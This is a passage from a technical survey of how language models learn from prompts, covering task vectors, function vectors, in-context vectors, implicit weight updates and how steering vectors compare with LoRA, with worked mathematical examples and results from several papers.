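Adding a vector shows that the vector is enough to trigger a task, but not that the model normally depends on the attention heads it came from. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this dependence by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Induction heads had been the leading explanation of in-context learning.

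Yin and Steinhardt disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over all the tasks, which removes whatever distinguishes one task from another. Because the two kinds of head score similarly on both measures, they disabled the top heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads reduced it considerably. In the smallest model, disabling either kind had about the same effect.

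Larger models therefore seem to depend on these heads when they learn from examples. But disabling a head also removes everything in its output that varies with the query, while a function vector adds back only the average output. The ablations are therefore stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the idea that a constant vector can replace them.

### In-context vectors, and tasks that suit one method only

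Liu, Ye and colleagues introduced a third method, in-context vectors, in 2023. It starts from pairs of texts, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite, and takes the principal direction of the differences between each pair's activations. In its simplest form, the principal direction of differences d_1, …, d_k is the unit vector u for which Σ(u·d_i)² is largest. The method resembles a difference in means when the differences mostly agree, because u then points along their mean. But u can point elsewhere when they vary widely. For example, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have mean (1, 0) but principal direction (0, 1).

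In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared in-context vectors with function vectors, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Following the original procedures, they added in-context vectors at every layer and every token, and function vectors at one layer about a third of the way through the model. Four of the six tasks needed a precise answer: antonyms, synonyms, capitals of countries and capitalising a word. The other two concerned style: making a toxic sentence harmless, and continuing a negative review in a positive tone.

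Function vectors outperformed in-context vectors on all four precise tasks. On capitalisation, function vectors raised the score from a baseline of 28.8% to 97.1%. In-context vectors built from demonstrations in the original format scored 25.9%, no better than the baseline. Their score rose to 66.5% when Brumley and colleagues changed the negative half of each pair to the same question with a random answer.

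On the style tasks the order reversed, and in-context vectors steered more strongly than function vectors. With function vectors, only 15.4% of review continuations were positive, compared with 23.8% without steering. With in-context vectors, 86.5% were positive, but the text became much more repetitive, and this score excludes the most repetitive outputs. A gentler format for the demonstrations kept the text more fluent but steered somewhat less. Results also varied considerably with the examples used to extract the vector.

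Brumley and colleagues link the pattern to the attention heads. Function vectors did well on tasks where the 20 most influential heads had a large effect, such as capitals, and badly where those heads had little effect, such as detoxification. A small set of heads may not carry a style. But part of the gap comes from where the vectors are added. When Brumley and colleagues added function vectors at two middle layers, performance on the style tasks improved by up to 21%, and in-context vectors got worse on every task when restricted to fewer layers. The comparison is therefore between two complete methods, not just their vectors. Still, neither method was a general replacement for examples in the prompt.

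### Mappings that one vector fails to carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a reason why some tasks resist. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. They derive this in a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax, trained to solve linear regression problems from example pairs (x_i, y_i). Up to a sign, its prediction for a new x is

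ŷ = W′x,  with W′ proportional to Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

Each example adds a rank-one matrix, so several examples can produce a matrix of higher rank. The vector at the arrow stores a weighted sum x̄ of the inputs and a weighted sum ȳ of the outputs, with the same weights. In a prompt without examples, this vector acts as one pair (x̄, ȳ), so W′ becomes ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one.

A matrix like this can't swap two different vectors, except a vector and its negative, because it turns every input into a multiple of ȳ. If it sends x to y and y back to x, both are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. Since x and y are different, c is −1.

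Dong and colleagues therefore built tasks that run in both directions. In one, the model has to change lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. Llama-7B did this perfectly with ten examples, but scored only 55% with a task vector in the style of Hendel and colleagues. It generally produced the right letter, but in the wrong case about half the time. With separate task vectors for the two directions, it scored 91% and 99%. When the task was to switch between singulars and plurals in both directions, the model scored 76% with examples and 51% with the vector. Task vectors worked well for copying letters (98%) and fairly well for antonyms (73%, against 83% with examples), which Dong and colleagues treat as the cases y = x and y = −x.

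The prediction holds up well, but the rank-one explanation can't be literally true of a language model. A rank-one matrix would map France and Japan to multiples of the same vector, so it couldn't produce both capitals, but task vectors do this easily. The model's later layers already store the capitals and only need a cue to retrieve them. A looser version of the conjecture, based on the ambiguity of a single example, is more plausible. An example of a lowercase letter becoming uppercase fits "make uppercase" as well as it fits "switch case".

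Their results for Llama-13B partly support this version. On two-way tasks, the vector scored 50.7%, one real example 44.8% and four real examples 67.2%. On linguistic tasks such as forming tenses, though, the vector scored 85.2% and one real example 56.2%, so if a task vector is a single example, it is much more effective than an ordinary pair of words.

To fix this, Dong and colleagues put examples back into the prompt and injected a separate task vector at each arrow. With four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% with no vector, 70.4% with a single vector and 72.5% with one per arrow. The gain is small, and the vectors no longer replace the examples in the prompt.

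### Training the vector instead of extracting it

An extracted vector may fail because no single vector would work, or because the extraction missed a good one. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, distinguished these cases by training a vector directly. They froze the model, added a vector θ to one activation, and adjusted θ by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable.

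The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and seven datasets, four of them for classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. The table gives average accuracies. With eight examples in the prompt and no vector, the model scored slightly under 80%.

| Where the vector acts | Patched activation (Hendel and colleagues) | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
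| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |

The extracted vectors recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy here, far below the 80–90% in the original experiments. The tasks are harder, and layer 16 of 32 is deeper than the layer Todd and colleagues recommend. But the trained vector also beat the extracted ones at every other single layer Yang and colleagues tried. The extracted vectors at layer 16 also fail the standard in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which counts a task vector as successfully formed only if it beats the bare query and comes close to few-shot performance.

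One vector was enough for these tasks, so the fault lay in how it was extracted. This supports the claim that steering can match a prompt, but it doesn't show that the prompt itself works through such a vector, because the training never used the prompt's activations. In that respect, training a vector is closer to fine-tuning. When vectors or weights were added only at the first layer, the trained vector reached 92.9% on film reviews, compared with 91.6% for a LoRA update with twice as many parameters and 85.7% for a prefix. Yang and colleagues didn't try the two-way tasks, so the limit that Dong and colleagues found may apply to trained vectors too.

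Todd and colleagues found that function vectors stop working when added in late layers, and inferred that they trigger nonlinear computation in subsequent layers. Yang and colleagues found that trained vectors still work in late layers, though less well, and that their influence is largely linear. On film reviews, for almost any layer at which they added a trained vector θ, they could approximate the change in the final activation by multiplying θ by a single matrix. This matrix mostly rotates θ towards the directions of the answer words when θ is added in early layers, while in late layers it mostly rescales θ.

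If the final change were the same for every review, it would raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" by the same amounts each time. It could make the model answer with one of the two words, but the model would have to tell good reviews from bad ones by itself. Another of their tests fits this reading. They trained a vector on one dataset of "true" or "false" judgements and applied it to others. It scored 46% on a second true-or-false dataset, no better than guessing, and close to zero on the rest, so it had apparently transferred the possible answers but not the ability to choose between them.

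### One position or many

All three extraction methods assume that the model represents the task in a specific place, and the first two read it from the last token. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) disputes this. In four models, a classifier identified the task from a single position with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at a single position never transferred the task to another prompt. Replacing the activations at several positions together, about 30% of the way through the model's layers, transferred it 96% of the time. Transfer depended mainly on whether the answers had compatible numbers of tokens.

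The paper suggests that earlier methods worked because averaging over many prompts captures this spread-out code indirectly. That could apply to function vectors, but Hendel and colleagues took each vector from a single prompt and still overrode the examples in most cases. The conflict more likely comes from the form of the answers. Hendel and colleagues used only single-token answers, so the model had to produce output only at the last position of the prompt. An answer with several tokens needs a format as well as a rule, and the format may be stored in the earlier answers in the prompt.

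According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), research on function vectors has mostly covered single-token answers and tasks that are easy to infer from examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models stay sensitive to the task throughout the context but form a representation that transfers to another prompt only when it is needed, rather than steadily refining one as examples accumulate. The paper also warns that methods limited to one token and one layer would miss representations spread over several. The evidence for a single compact vector is therefore good for single-token answers but weak for longer ones.

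### How a task vector relates to a difference in means

Suppose we compute a difference in means between queries with examples in front of them and the same queries alone. Hendel and colleagues' patch replaces the arrow's activation h(x) with θ, which is the same as adding θ − h(x). The average of this shift over many queries and sets of examples equals that difference in means.

The individual shifts still differ because h(x) depends on the query. If two queries produce activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) at the arrow token, and θ is (2, 4), patching replaces both activations with (2, 4). This is the same as adding (1, 4) to the first and (−1, 4) to the second. Adding the difference in means, (0, 4), gives (1, 4) and (3, 4) instead. Because patching erases the query information already at the arrow token, which addition keeps, the later layers have to get the query from its own token.

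Some methods don't subtract a baseline. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual task vector as a plain average of activations at the arrow token in one layer, and Todd and colleagues used a similar average for comparison. Adding such an average to a run also adds a second copy of whatever the arrow's activations contain even without examples. Todd and colleagues' average reached only 9.5% accuracy on bare queries in GPT-J, but because they subtracted nothing, this result isn't evidence against using a difference in means.

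A function vector is further removed from the prompt's effect. It is the sum of outputs from heads in several layers, added at one layer, possibly before some of those heads have run. So it need not match the shift the prompt causes at that layer or any other.

| Vector | How one builds it | Where one adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Patched task vector | One activation from one prompt with examples | Replaces the last token's activation at a middle layer |
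| Function vector | Sum of the mean outputs of selected heads | Last token, about a third of the way through |
| In-context vector | Principal direction of differences between paired texts | Every token and layer |
| Trained task vector | Gradient descent on correct answers | Any chosen tokens and layers |
| Difference in means | Mean over one set of texts minus mean over another | Often one layer, at every token after the user's prompt |

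Task vectors and steering vectors both add a constant, so any variation in the answers comes from what the later layers do with it. A vector for sycophancy should push every answer the same way, while with a vector for capitals, those layers have to produce Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. Yang and colleagues also trained a vector on a dataset from the steering literature, in which one of two answers favours short-term rewards. A language model rated the responses produced with this vector as more short-sighted than those produced with examples in the prompt.

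In practice, the strength of steering vectors has been easier to adjust than that of function vectors. Panickssery and colleagues could strengthen, weaken or reverse a trait by changing the multiplier m, but when Brumley and colleagues tried to vary the strength of function vectors, the model's output became incoherent.

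## The view that a prompt is an implicit weight update

A developer can give a model the same worked examples by placing them in the prompt or by fine-tuning on them. Since 2022, several groups have proposed that the prompt also works through a kind of weight update while the model runs. This update would be implicit because the stored weights don't change, but the proposals differ in what they mean by "implicit". The earliest ones made a specific claim about how the model learns, while later ones make much weaker claims that can be proved exactly.

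### In-context learning as gradient descent

Fine-tuning changes weights by gradient descent. It computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the training examples, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For linear regression, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can reproduce one such step. With N examples (x_i, y_i), a linear model y = Wx and a step size η, a gradient step on the squared error changes W by

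ΔW = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − W x_i) x_iᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

This is a sum of values y_i, each weighted by the dot product of a key x_i with a query x. An attention head computes the same sum if it uses linear attention, which omits the softmax step that exponentiates and normalises the weights. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with η = 0.4, the gradient step gives W = 0.2 · (2·1 + 4·2) = 2, which predicts 6 for x = 3. Linear attention computes 0.2 · (2·3 + 4·6) = 6 without forming W.

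Von Oswald's group also trained a single layer of linear attention on randomly drawn regression tasks. The trained layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction after harmless rescaling. The group expected these findings to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models. They described attention as having a dual form of gradient descent and in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and reported that in-context learning behaves similarly to explicit fine-tuning on real tasks. But the exact correspondence is between gradient descent and linear attention, and *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that transformers in practice use softmax attention.

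The main objection came from Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They distinguish the hypothesis that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt from the hypothesis that models trained on ordinary text do so. The experiments on regression support only the first, because those models were trained on sequences of examples from the same kind of task they were tested on. The hand-built weights also differ from those of real models. In a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, but Shen and colleagues found far fewer entries near zero. One of the constructed matrices contains the factor η/N, so it would have to change with the number of examples in the prompt.

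They also make a more general argument about the order of examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but the order of examples in a prompt affects a model's answers. In tests with LLaMA-7B on ten orderings of eight examples, in-context learning was also more sensitive to order than SGD and Adam, two variants of gradient descent. This is good evidence against a literal equivalence with the usual training algorithms, though in-context learning could still be equivalent to some other procedure that processes examples one at a time.

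Shen and colleagues' direct comparison is less convincing. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples for 200 passes, then compared its ten most probable next tokens with those of the unmodified model given the same examples in its prompt. The overlap was small, and smaller than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. But most pairs of models fine-tuned with different training settings also overlapped little, so a small overlap does not show that prompting works differently from gradient descent. Fine-tuning on only eight examples also overfits. Its accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

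### The token patch

Dherin and colleagues drop the assumption that the update comes from gradient descent, and they keep the softmax. Their update is the token patch, a change to the MLP's first matrix W that makes up for removing the prompt at one token. As before, attention gives A(x) at token x without the prompt and A(C, x) with it, and δ is the difference. A change M works if

(W + M) A(x) = W A(C, x),  or equivalently  M A(x) = Wδ

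They call this the representation-matching equation. Other changes might also give the same output, since the rest of the MLP can map different inputs to the same result, but those changes would be hard to find.

Many matrices satisfy the equation, because it only fixes what M does to a single vector. The theorem picks out the smallest, as measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). If A(x) is not zero, exactly one matrix is smallest, the patch already used in the toy layer:

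ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

This is because any other solution has the form ΔW + K, where K A(x) = 0 since both solutions map A(x) to the same vector. ΔW and K are therefore perpendicular when their entries are treated as vectors, so ‖ΔW + K‖² = ‖ΔW‖² + ‖K‖², and any nonzero K makes the patch larger. ΔW has rank one because it maps every input to a multiple of Wδ.

In the toy layer, where W is the identity, A(x) = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), the patch is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). For an attention output u, the patch adds Wδ multiplied by (A(x)·u) / ‖A(x)‖². It therefore adds nothing at a token where u is (0, 1). Where u is (3, 1), it adds (0, 3), three times the original shift, regardless of how the prompt would have changed that token.

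The patch's effect on other tokens depends on having chosen the smallest patch. Dherin and colleagues also describe every other rank-one solution, which replaces A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖² with wᵀ / (w·A(x)) for any vector w that is not perpendicular to A(x). With w = (1, 1), the patch becomes [0 0; 1 1]. It also sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it reproduces the prompt's effect at x just as exactly, but at (0, 1) it adds (0, 1) where the smallest patch adds nothing. A patch's effect on other tokens therefore tells us little about the prompt's effect on them.

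### Skip connections and several layers

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP. If A(x) now includes the token's own activation, the block computes, apart from normalisation,

A(x) + W′ g(W A(x) + b) + b′

where g is the MLP's nonlinear function, W′ its last matrix and b′ its last bias. The matrix patch corrects the MLP's input, but the first term is still A(x) instead of A(C, x). Dherin and colleagues close this gap by adding the missing vector to the last bias:

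Δb′ = δ

In the example, the patched MLP gives the same output without the prompt as the original MLP gives with it. The skip connection carries (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the bias adds the missing (0, 1).

They compare the update's matrix to the rank-one edits that other researchers use to change individual facts stored in a model, and its vector to a steering vector. For a single token, though, adding δ to the attention output before it splits into the MLP and the skip connection corrects both paths at once, so the weight update is another way of writing the activation shift.

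The argument extends to a stack of layers. Once the patched first layer produces the same output as in the prompted run, the second layer receives the same input as in that run, and one can compute its patch in the same way. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer with normalisation and skip connections, trained on linear regression. Over 100 test tasks, each layer's output matched the prompted run to about one part in a million. Because the theorem follows from the algebra alone, the check shows only that rounding errors don't build up in a network of this size.

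### Patches for current models

The vector part of the patch needs a bias at the end of the block, which many current models lack. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can replace it, beginning with Google's open Gemma models.

Let v be the residual stream after attention. A Gemma block divides v by the root mean square of its entries and rescales it, which gives z. The MLP multiplies z by two matrices, W_gate and W_up, and combines the results. It then normalises its output to a vector h and multiplies each coordinate of h by the matching entry of a trained scale m. Writing ⊙ for this coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the block's output is v + m ⊙ h. With a subscript C for the prompted run, the patches are

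ΔW_gate = W_gate (z_C − z) zᵀ / ‖z‖²

ΔW_up = W_up (z_C − z) zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Δm = (v_C − v) / h_C, coordinate by coordinate

The first two make the MLP produce h_C, and the third makes the scale add the difference that the bias would have added. The match is exact if z is not zero and no coordinate of h_C is zero.

Suppose the missing vector v_C − v is (1, 1) and h_C is (0.5, 2). Then Δm is (2, 0.5). If the first coordinate of h_C were 0.001, the first coordinate of Δm would have to be 1,000. Changing the scale also looks less like steering than changing the bias does, because it adds Δm ⊙ h, which varies with h, instead of the same vector at every token. At a token where h is (1, 1), it would add (2, 0.5) instead of (1, 1).

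Goldwaser and colleagues then give general conditions that guarantee an exact patch for each token. The first part of the MLP must be input-controllable, meaning a parameter change can make the old input produce what the new input would have produced. The last part must be output-controllable, meaning a parameter change can add any vector to its output. The relevant activations must also be nonzero. Llama and Falcon meet the second condition through the MLP's last matrix, which gets its own rank-one patch. The framework also covers Mistral, Qwen, GPT-2 and mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

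This view fails for a block that ends in normalisation with a fixed scale. The normalisation limits the length of the MLP's output, so the MLP cannot reproduce a large enough shift from attention. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, no real model has this design.

In one test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. At each step, they computed new patches that absorbed the prompt and all the text generated so far, removed both from the input, and compared the patched model's next-token prediction with the original's. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models always chose the same token. In a less precise 16-bit format, they agreed 87.5% of the time, because the formula for Δm divides by very small numbers. Moving most of the change from the scale into the MLP's last matrix raised agreement to 100%. The method also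 worked for Falcon 7B, and for Gemma 3 4B with an image in the prompt.

### How much the identity explains

One could object that this result was guaranteed. Given a nonzero vector and any second vector, some matrix maps the first to the second, and the theorem applies that fact to the outputs of attention with and without a prompt. It holds for every prompt and all weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, which can't learn anything useful from examples. It also holds with a recurrent network, an older design that reads text step by step, in place of attention. Because the theorem is equally true of models that learn in context and models that don't, it can't by itself explain why some models learn this way.

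Dherin and colleagues concede much of this. They call the update implicit because the hardware never performs it; the ordinary run only gives the same output as a different computation would. They describe δ as a tool for comparing two runs, not as a quantity the model computes in one. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise write that a context can be compressed into weights without the transformer actually carrying out this learning procedure. They also note that the last layer alone could in principle absorb the entire context, though rounding errors make this unreliable. So the mathematics doesn't determine where in the model the supposed update happens.

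The concession also applies to gradient descent, which Dherin and colleagues bring back in another form. As one adds prompt tokens c_1, c_2 and so on, the patch for x changes step by step, and they write each step as

W_{i+1} = W_i − h ∇L_i(W_i),  with L_i(W) = trace(Δ_iᵀ W)

Here h is a step size, L_i is a loss that changes with each token, and Δ_i measures how much the next token changes the attention output at x. But one can write any sequence of matrices as gradient steps like these, because the gradient of trace(GᵀW) with respect to W is G, and G can be any matrix. They acknowledge this and say that the substance of the result is in what Δ_i measures. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, the steps add up to one ordinary gradient step on the squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

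Two of their experiments go beyond the algebra. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit updates from a prompt with actual fine-tuning of the MLP on the same examples. Both reduced the test error in similar ways, and their weight changes were closely aligned in direction. They then replaced attention with a recurrent network. With attention, each further example changed the implicit update less and less, while with the recurrent network the changes did not converge. These results are some evidence about how a trained transformer uses examples, but they come from models trained to do regression from examples, so the objection of Shen and colleagues applies to them too.

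Dherin and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that steering vectors and rank-one edits act on the same mechanism by which a model adapts to a prompt. The theorem doesn't support this, because it shows that a vector and a matrix can reproduce a prompt's effect at one token, but not that the steering vectors people use resemble those updates.

The identity also holds only for one token at a time. A developer must recompute the patch for every new token by running the model with the prompt, which removes any practical advantage. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore present their result as a description of how a prompt affects each token, not as a way to run models with less compute. Brian Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that the attention weights of standard transformers can't absorb a context exactly. Dherin and colleagues argue that MLP weights, by contrast, can. But Chen's group wanted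 a single conversion that works for every query, and the token patch doesn't provide one either. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their own formula suggests no single exact update exists in general, so the practical question is how well an approximate one works.

### From many patches to one vector and one matrix

*Transmuting prompts into weights*, from an overlapping group at Google, looks for a single vector and a single matrix to replace an instruction at all tokens. It calls them the thought vector and the thought matrix. The first step is to run the model on a set of texts with and without the instruction and record the shift δ_i at each of n tokens. The thought vector is the v that minimises the total squared error Σ_i ‖δ_i − v‖². If δ̄ is the mean of the shifts, this error equals

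Σ_i ‖δ_i − δ̄‖² + n ‖v − δ̄‖²

The first term doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = δ̄, so the best single vector is the mean of the differences. Since the texts are the same in both runs, this equals the mean activation with the instruction minus the mean activation without it, which is the steering vector that the difference-in-means method computes.

This justifies the recipe, but only in a limited way. The mean is the best constant vector for matching activations, but it may not be the best for producing the right answers. Yang and colleagues' trained task vectors, which were fitted to answers, did much better than extracted ones. The derivation also compares an instruction with no instruction, while Panickssery and colleagues compared two opposite answers. Because the derivation sets the strength m to 1, it doesn't support the larger or negative strengths that people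 use in steering. No choice of v removes the first term of the error, which is the spread of the shifts around their mean.

The thought matrix can reduce that remaining error because its output varies with the token. If a_i is the attention output at token i without the instruction, the matrix M minimises Σ_i ‖M a_i − Wδ_i‖². The solution is

M = (Σ_i Wδ_i a_iᵀ) Z⁻¹,  with Z = Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ

The best-fitting matrix is unique if Z is invertible, which requires the vectors a_i to span the whole activation space. With fewer tokens than dimensions, many matrices fit equally well. Adding a penalty on large entries (ridge regression) makes the solution unique and also guards against overfitting.

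The toy layer shows how the two compare. Its three tokens have attention outputs (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2), at which the prompt causes the shifts (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The best vector is the mean shift, (1/3, 1/3), with a total squared error of 4/3. The formula for the best matrix gives

M = [−1/3 1/3; 2/3 −1/6]

which produces the shifts (−1/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3) and (1/3, 1/3). Each misses its target by 1/3 in both coordinates, and the total squared error is 2/3. The matrix has half the error of the vector, but it matches none of the three tokens exactly.

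In a full model, the algorithm goes through the layers in order. At each one, it compares the attention outputs of the original model with the instruction to those of the patched model without it. It then computes a vector and a matrix, scales them by a step size, and adds them to the patched model. Gemma has no bias term to hold the vector, so the method folds it into the MLP's last matrix. The scores below are for the vector and matrix together, so they don't show the effect of the vector alone.

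### Results on Gemma 3 1B

The table compares the original model with an instruction in its prompt to the patched model without one.

| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without prompt | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | Accuracy |
| Multiplying three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | Accuracy |
| French to English, single words | 97.4% | 92.7% | Similarity of meaning |
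| Spanish to English, single words | 98.4% | 95.0% | Similarity of meaning |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% | Exact match |
| Rewriting toxic comments | 6.7% | 6.2% | Toxicity (lower is better) |
| Recalling a new 8-entry dictionary | 100% | 99% | Accuracy |
| Recalling a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% | Accuracy |

Ten examples were enough to make one fixed patch that reproduced most of the instruction's effect in arithmetic, translation and detoxification, which is much more than the token-by-token theorem guarantees. But the tests are small and somewhat lenient. The arithmetic figure is the best accuracy over ten update steps, each measured on 20 new problems. The translation scores come from BERT, an older language model, which rates how close two words are in meaning, so a wrong word with a similar meaning can still score well. In detoxification, the patched model removed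 slightly more toxicity than the prompted one but kept less of the meaning, with a similarity of 62.2% to human-approved rewrites, compared with 68.1% for the prompted model.

The drop from 79.0% to 47.6% on capitals is a clear failure. *Transmuting prompts into weights* describes the results on translation and capitals as "highly comparable to full prompting", which fits only the translation results. The model can name most of the capitals when asked, and in larger models function vectors also worked well on this task. A likelier cause is the fitting, which used only five examples here, but the experiment can't rule out that this instruction needs a shift that varies too much from token to token.

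The dictionary test is harder in a different way, because the pairs of keys and values were invented and the model couldn't have learned them in training. The patch has to carry the information itself, instead of cueing something that later layers already store. It did so almost perfectly for up to 16 entries, as long as the questions had the same wording as those used to compute it, such as asking what the value of a given key "equals". When the wording changed to, for example, "what value corresponds to" the key, accuracy fell:

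| Dictionary entries | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

*Transmuting prompts into weights* attributes the drop to overfitting and proposes better regularisation. A more varied set of questions might also help. Dherin and colleagues fitted a fixed patch to between one and 100 queries in a one-layer regression model, and its error on new queries fell towards its error on the fitted ones as the number grew. But two-dimensional regression inputs can vary far less than the wording of a question in English. When the dictionary stays in the prompt, attention computes a new shift for each wording. The patch has only the shifts it was fitted to, and for 32 entries it gave the wrong answer to more than half of the reworded questions.

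## The view that a steering vector is a restricted weight update

Adding a steering vector v with strength m at every token shifts all tokens equally, so by the bias identity, a changed bias can replace the vector exactly at any strength. If the last step of an MLP computes W₂s + b₂ from its hidden values s, the new bias is b₂ + m·v. Adding the vector to the MLP's output or to the residual stream just after it has the same effect, because the skip connection only adds another term to the sum. By contrast, a fixed weight change can usually replace a prompt only approximately, because a prompt shifts different tokens by different amounts.

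The model needs a bias at that point, though. Gemma has none, so *Transmuting prompts into weights* folded its vector into the MLP's last matrix. That can't be exact for all inputs, for a reason that also distinguishes steering from LoRA.

### Why a vector is not a rank-one LoRA

In a rank-one LoRA, B is a single column and A is a single row. For an input x, the update adds B(Ax) to the layer's output. Since Ax is a number, the added vector always lies along B. This resembles steering with v = B, and Adila and colleagues write that one can view an activation update as a rank-one LoRA limited to a single direction.

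With B = v, the update adds a multiple of v, but the multiple depends on the input. If A = (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both receive v, as they would under steering, but (2, 0) receives 2v and (1, −1) receives nothing. No other choice of A fixes this, because doubling an input always doubles Ax, while a steering vector stays the same. No matrix of any rank can add the same nonzero vector to every possible input, since a matrix sends the zero vector to zero.

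A layer in a real model doesn't receive every possible input, so the match can be close in practice. If the inputs are (10, 1), (10, −1) and (11, 0), then A = (0.1, 0) gives 1, 1 and 1.1, and the three inputs receive almost the same vector. A rank-one LoRA can therefore approximate steering when activations share a large common component. How closely it does so depends on the texts, while the bias identity holds for any text.

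It is more accurate to describe a rank-one LoRA as steering whose strength depends on the input. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, built a steering method of this form to stop models from reproducing training text word for word. It changes an activation h by

−β(u·h)v

where β sets the strength, the probe u measures how much correction a token needs, and v is the direction of the correction. This is the rank-one matrix −βvuᵀ applied to h. Zhang and colleagues apply it only when u·h is large enough in absolute value, so that most tokens stay untouched. With this threshold, the correction is no longer a linear function of h, and no single matrix reproduces it.

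### Which weight updates look like steering

LoRA can be applied to several matrices inside attention, and its resemblance to steering depends on which. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (2026) compares them in linear attention, which omits the softmax. If W_O is the matrix that writes a head's result into the residual stream, the output at token i is

o_i = W_O Σ_j (q_i·k_j) v_j,  with v_j = W_V h_j

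Suppose a rank-one update changes W_V to W_V + baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Each value v_j then changes by (a·h_j)b, and the output changes by

[Σ_j (q_i·k_j)(a·h_j)] W_O b

The bracket is a number, so every shift lies along W_O b, and the text changes only its size and sign. A rank-one update baᵀ to W_O similarly gives shifts along b. The same holds for softmax attention at that layer's output if only W_V or W_O changes, because neither matrix affects the layer's attention weights.

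An update baᵀ to the query matrix changes the output by

(a·h_i) Σ_j (b·k_j) W_O v_j

This shift is a weighted sum of values from the context, so its direction depends on the context. For example, let W_O be the identity, let a·h_i = 1, and let two context tokens have values (1, 0) and (0, 1). If b·k_j is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, the shift is (1, 0). In a context where the products are 0 and 2, the shift is (0, 2). Updates to the key matrix behave the same way.

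*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves both results and confirms them in experiments. Updates to values or outputs produced activation shifts of exactly rank one. Updates to queries or keys produced shifts spread over more directions and needed larger weight changes to affect behaviour as much. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the changes to queries and keys contributed meaningfully, and their effects didn't simply add to those of the changes to values and outputs.

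The result therefore supports the view for at most half of attention. Even there, only the direction of the shift is fixed, whereas a steering vector also fixes its size. Developers also commonly apply LoRA to the query and value matrices together, with a rank above one, so the update can shift the output in several directions while also changing which tokens the model attends to.

### Two proofs of equivalence with LoRA

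Two papers from 2025 nevertheless claim to prove that a form of steering is equivalent to LoRA or contained in it. Neither uses a constant vector. In *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a small model, GPT-2, to read each query and produce a vector c of 768 numbers. A trained matrix E for each layer of the large model then turns c into a steering vector. Written as a row, the last token's activation becomes

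h → h + λcE

where λ is a fixed strength. LoRA with factors W_down and W_up changes it by xW_down W_up, where x is the token's activation, also written as a row. Kang and colleagues set LoRA's rank equal to the length of c. Their theorem states that LoRA can then reproduce any adaptive vector with static factors, meaning factors that don't depend on the query.

The proof sets W_up = E and looks for a W_down that satisfies

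xW_down = λc

This has a solution whenever x isn't zero, and Kang and colleagues choose

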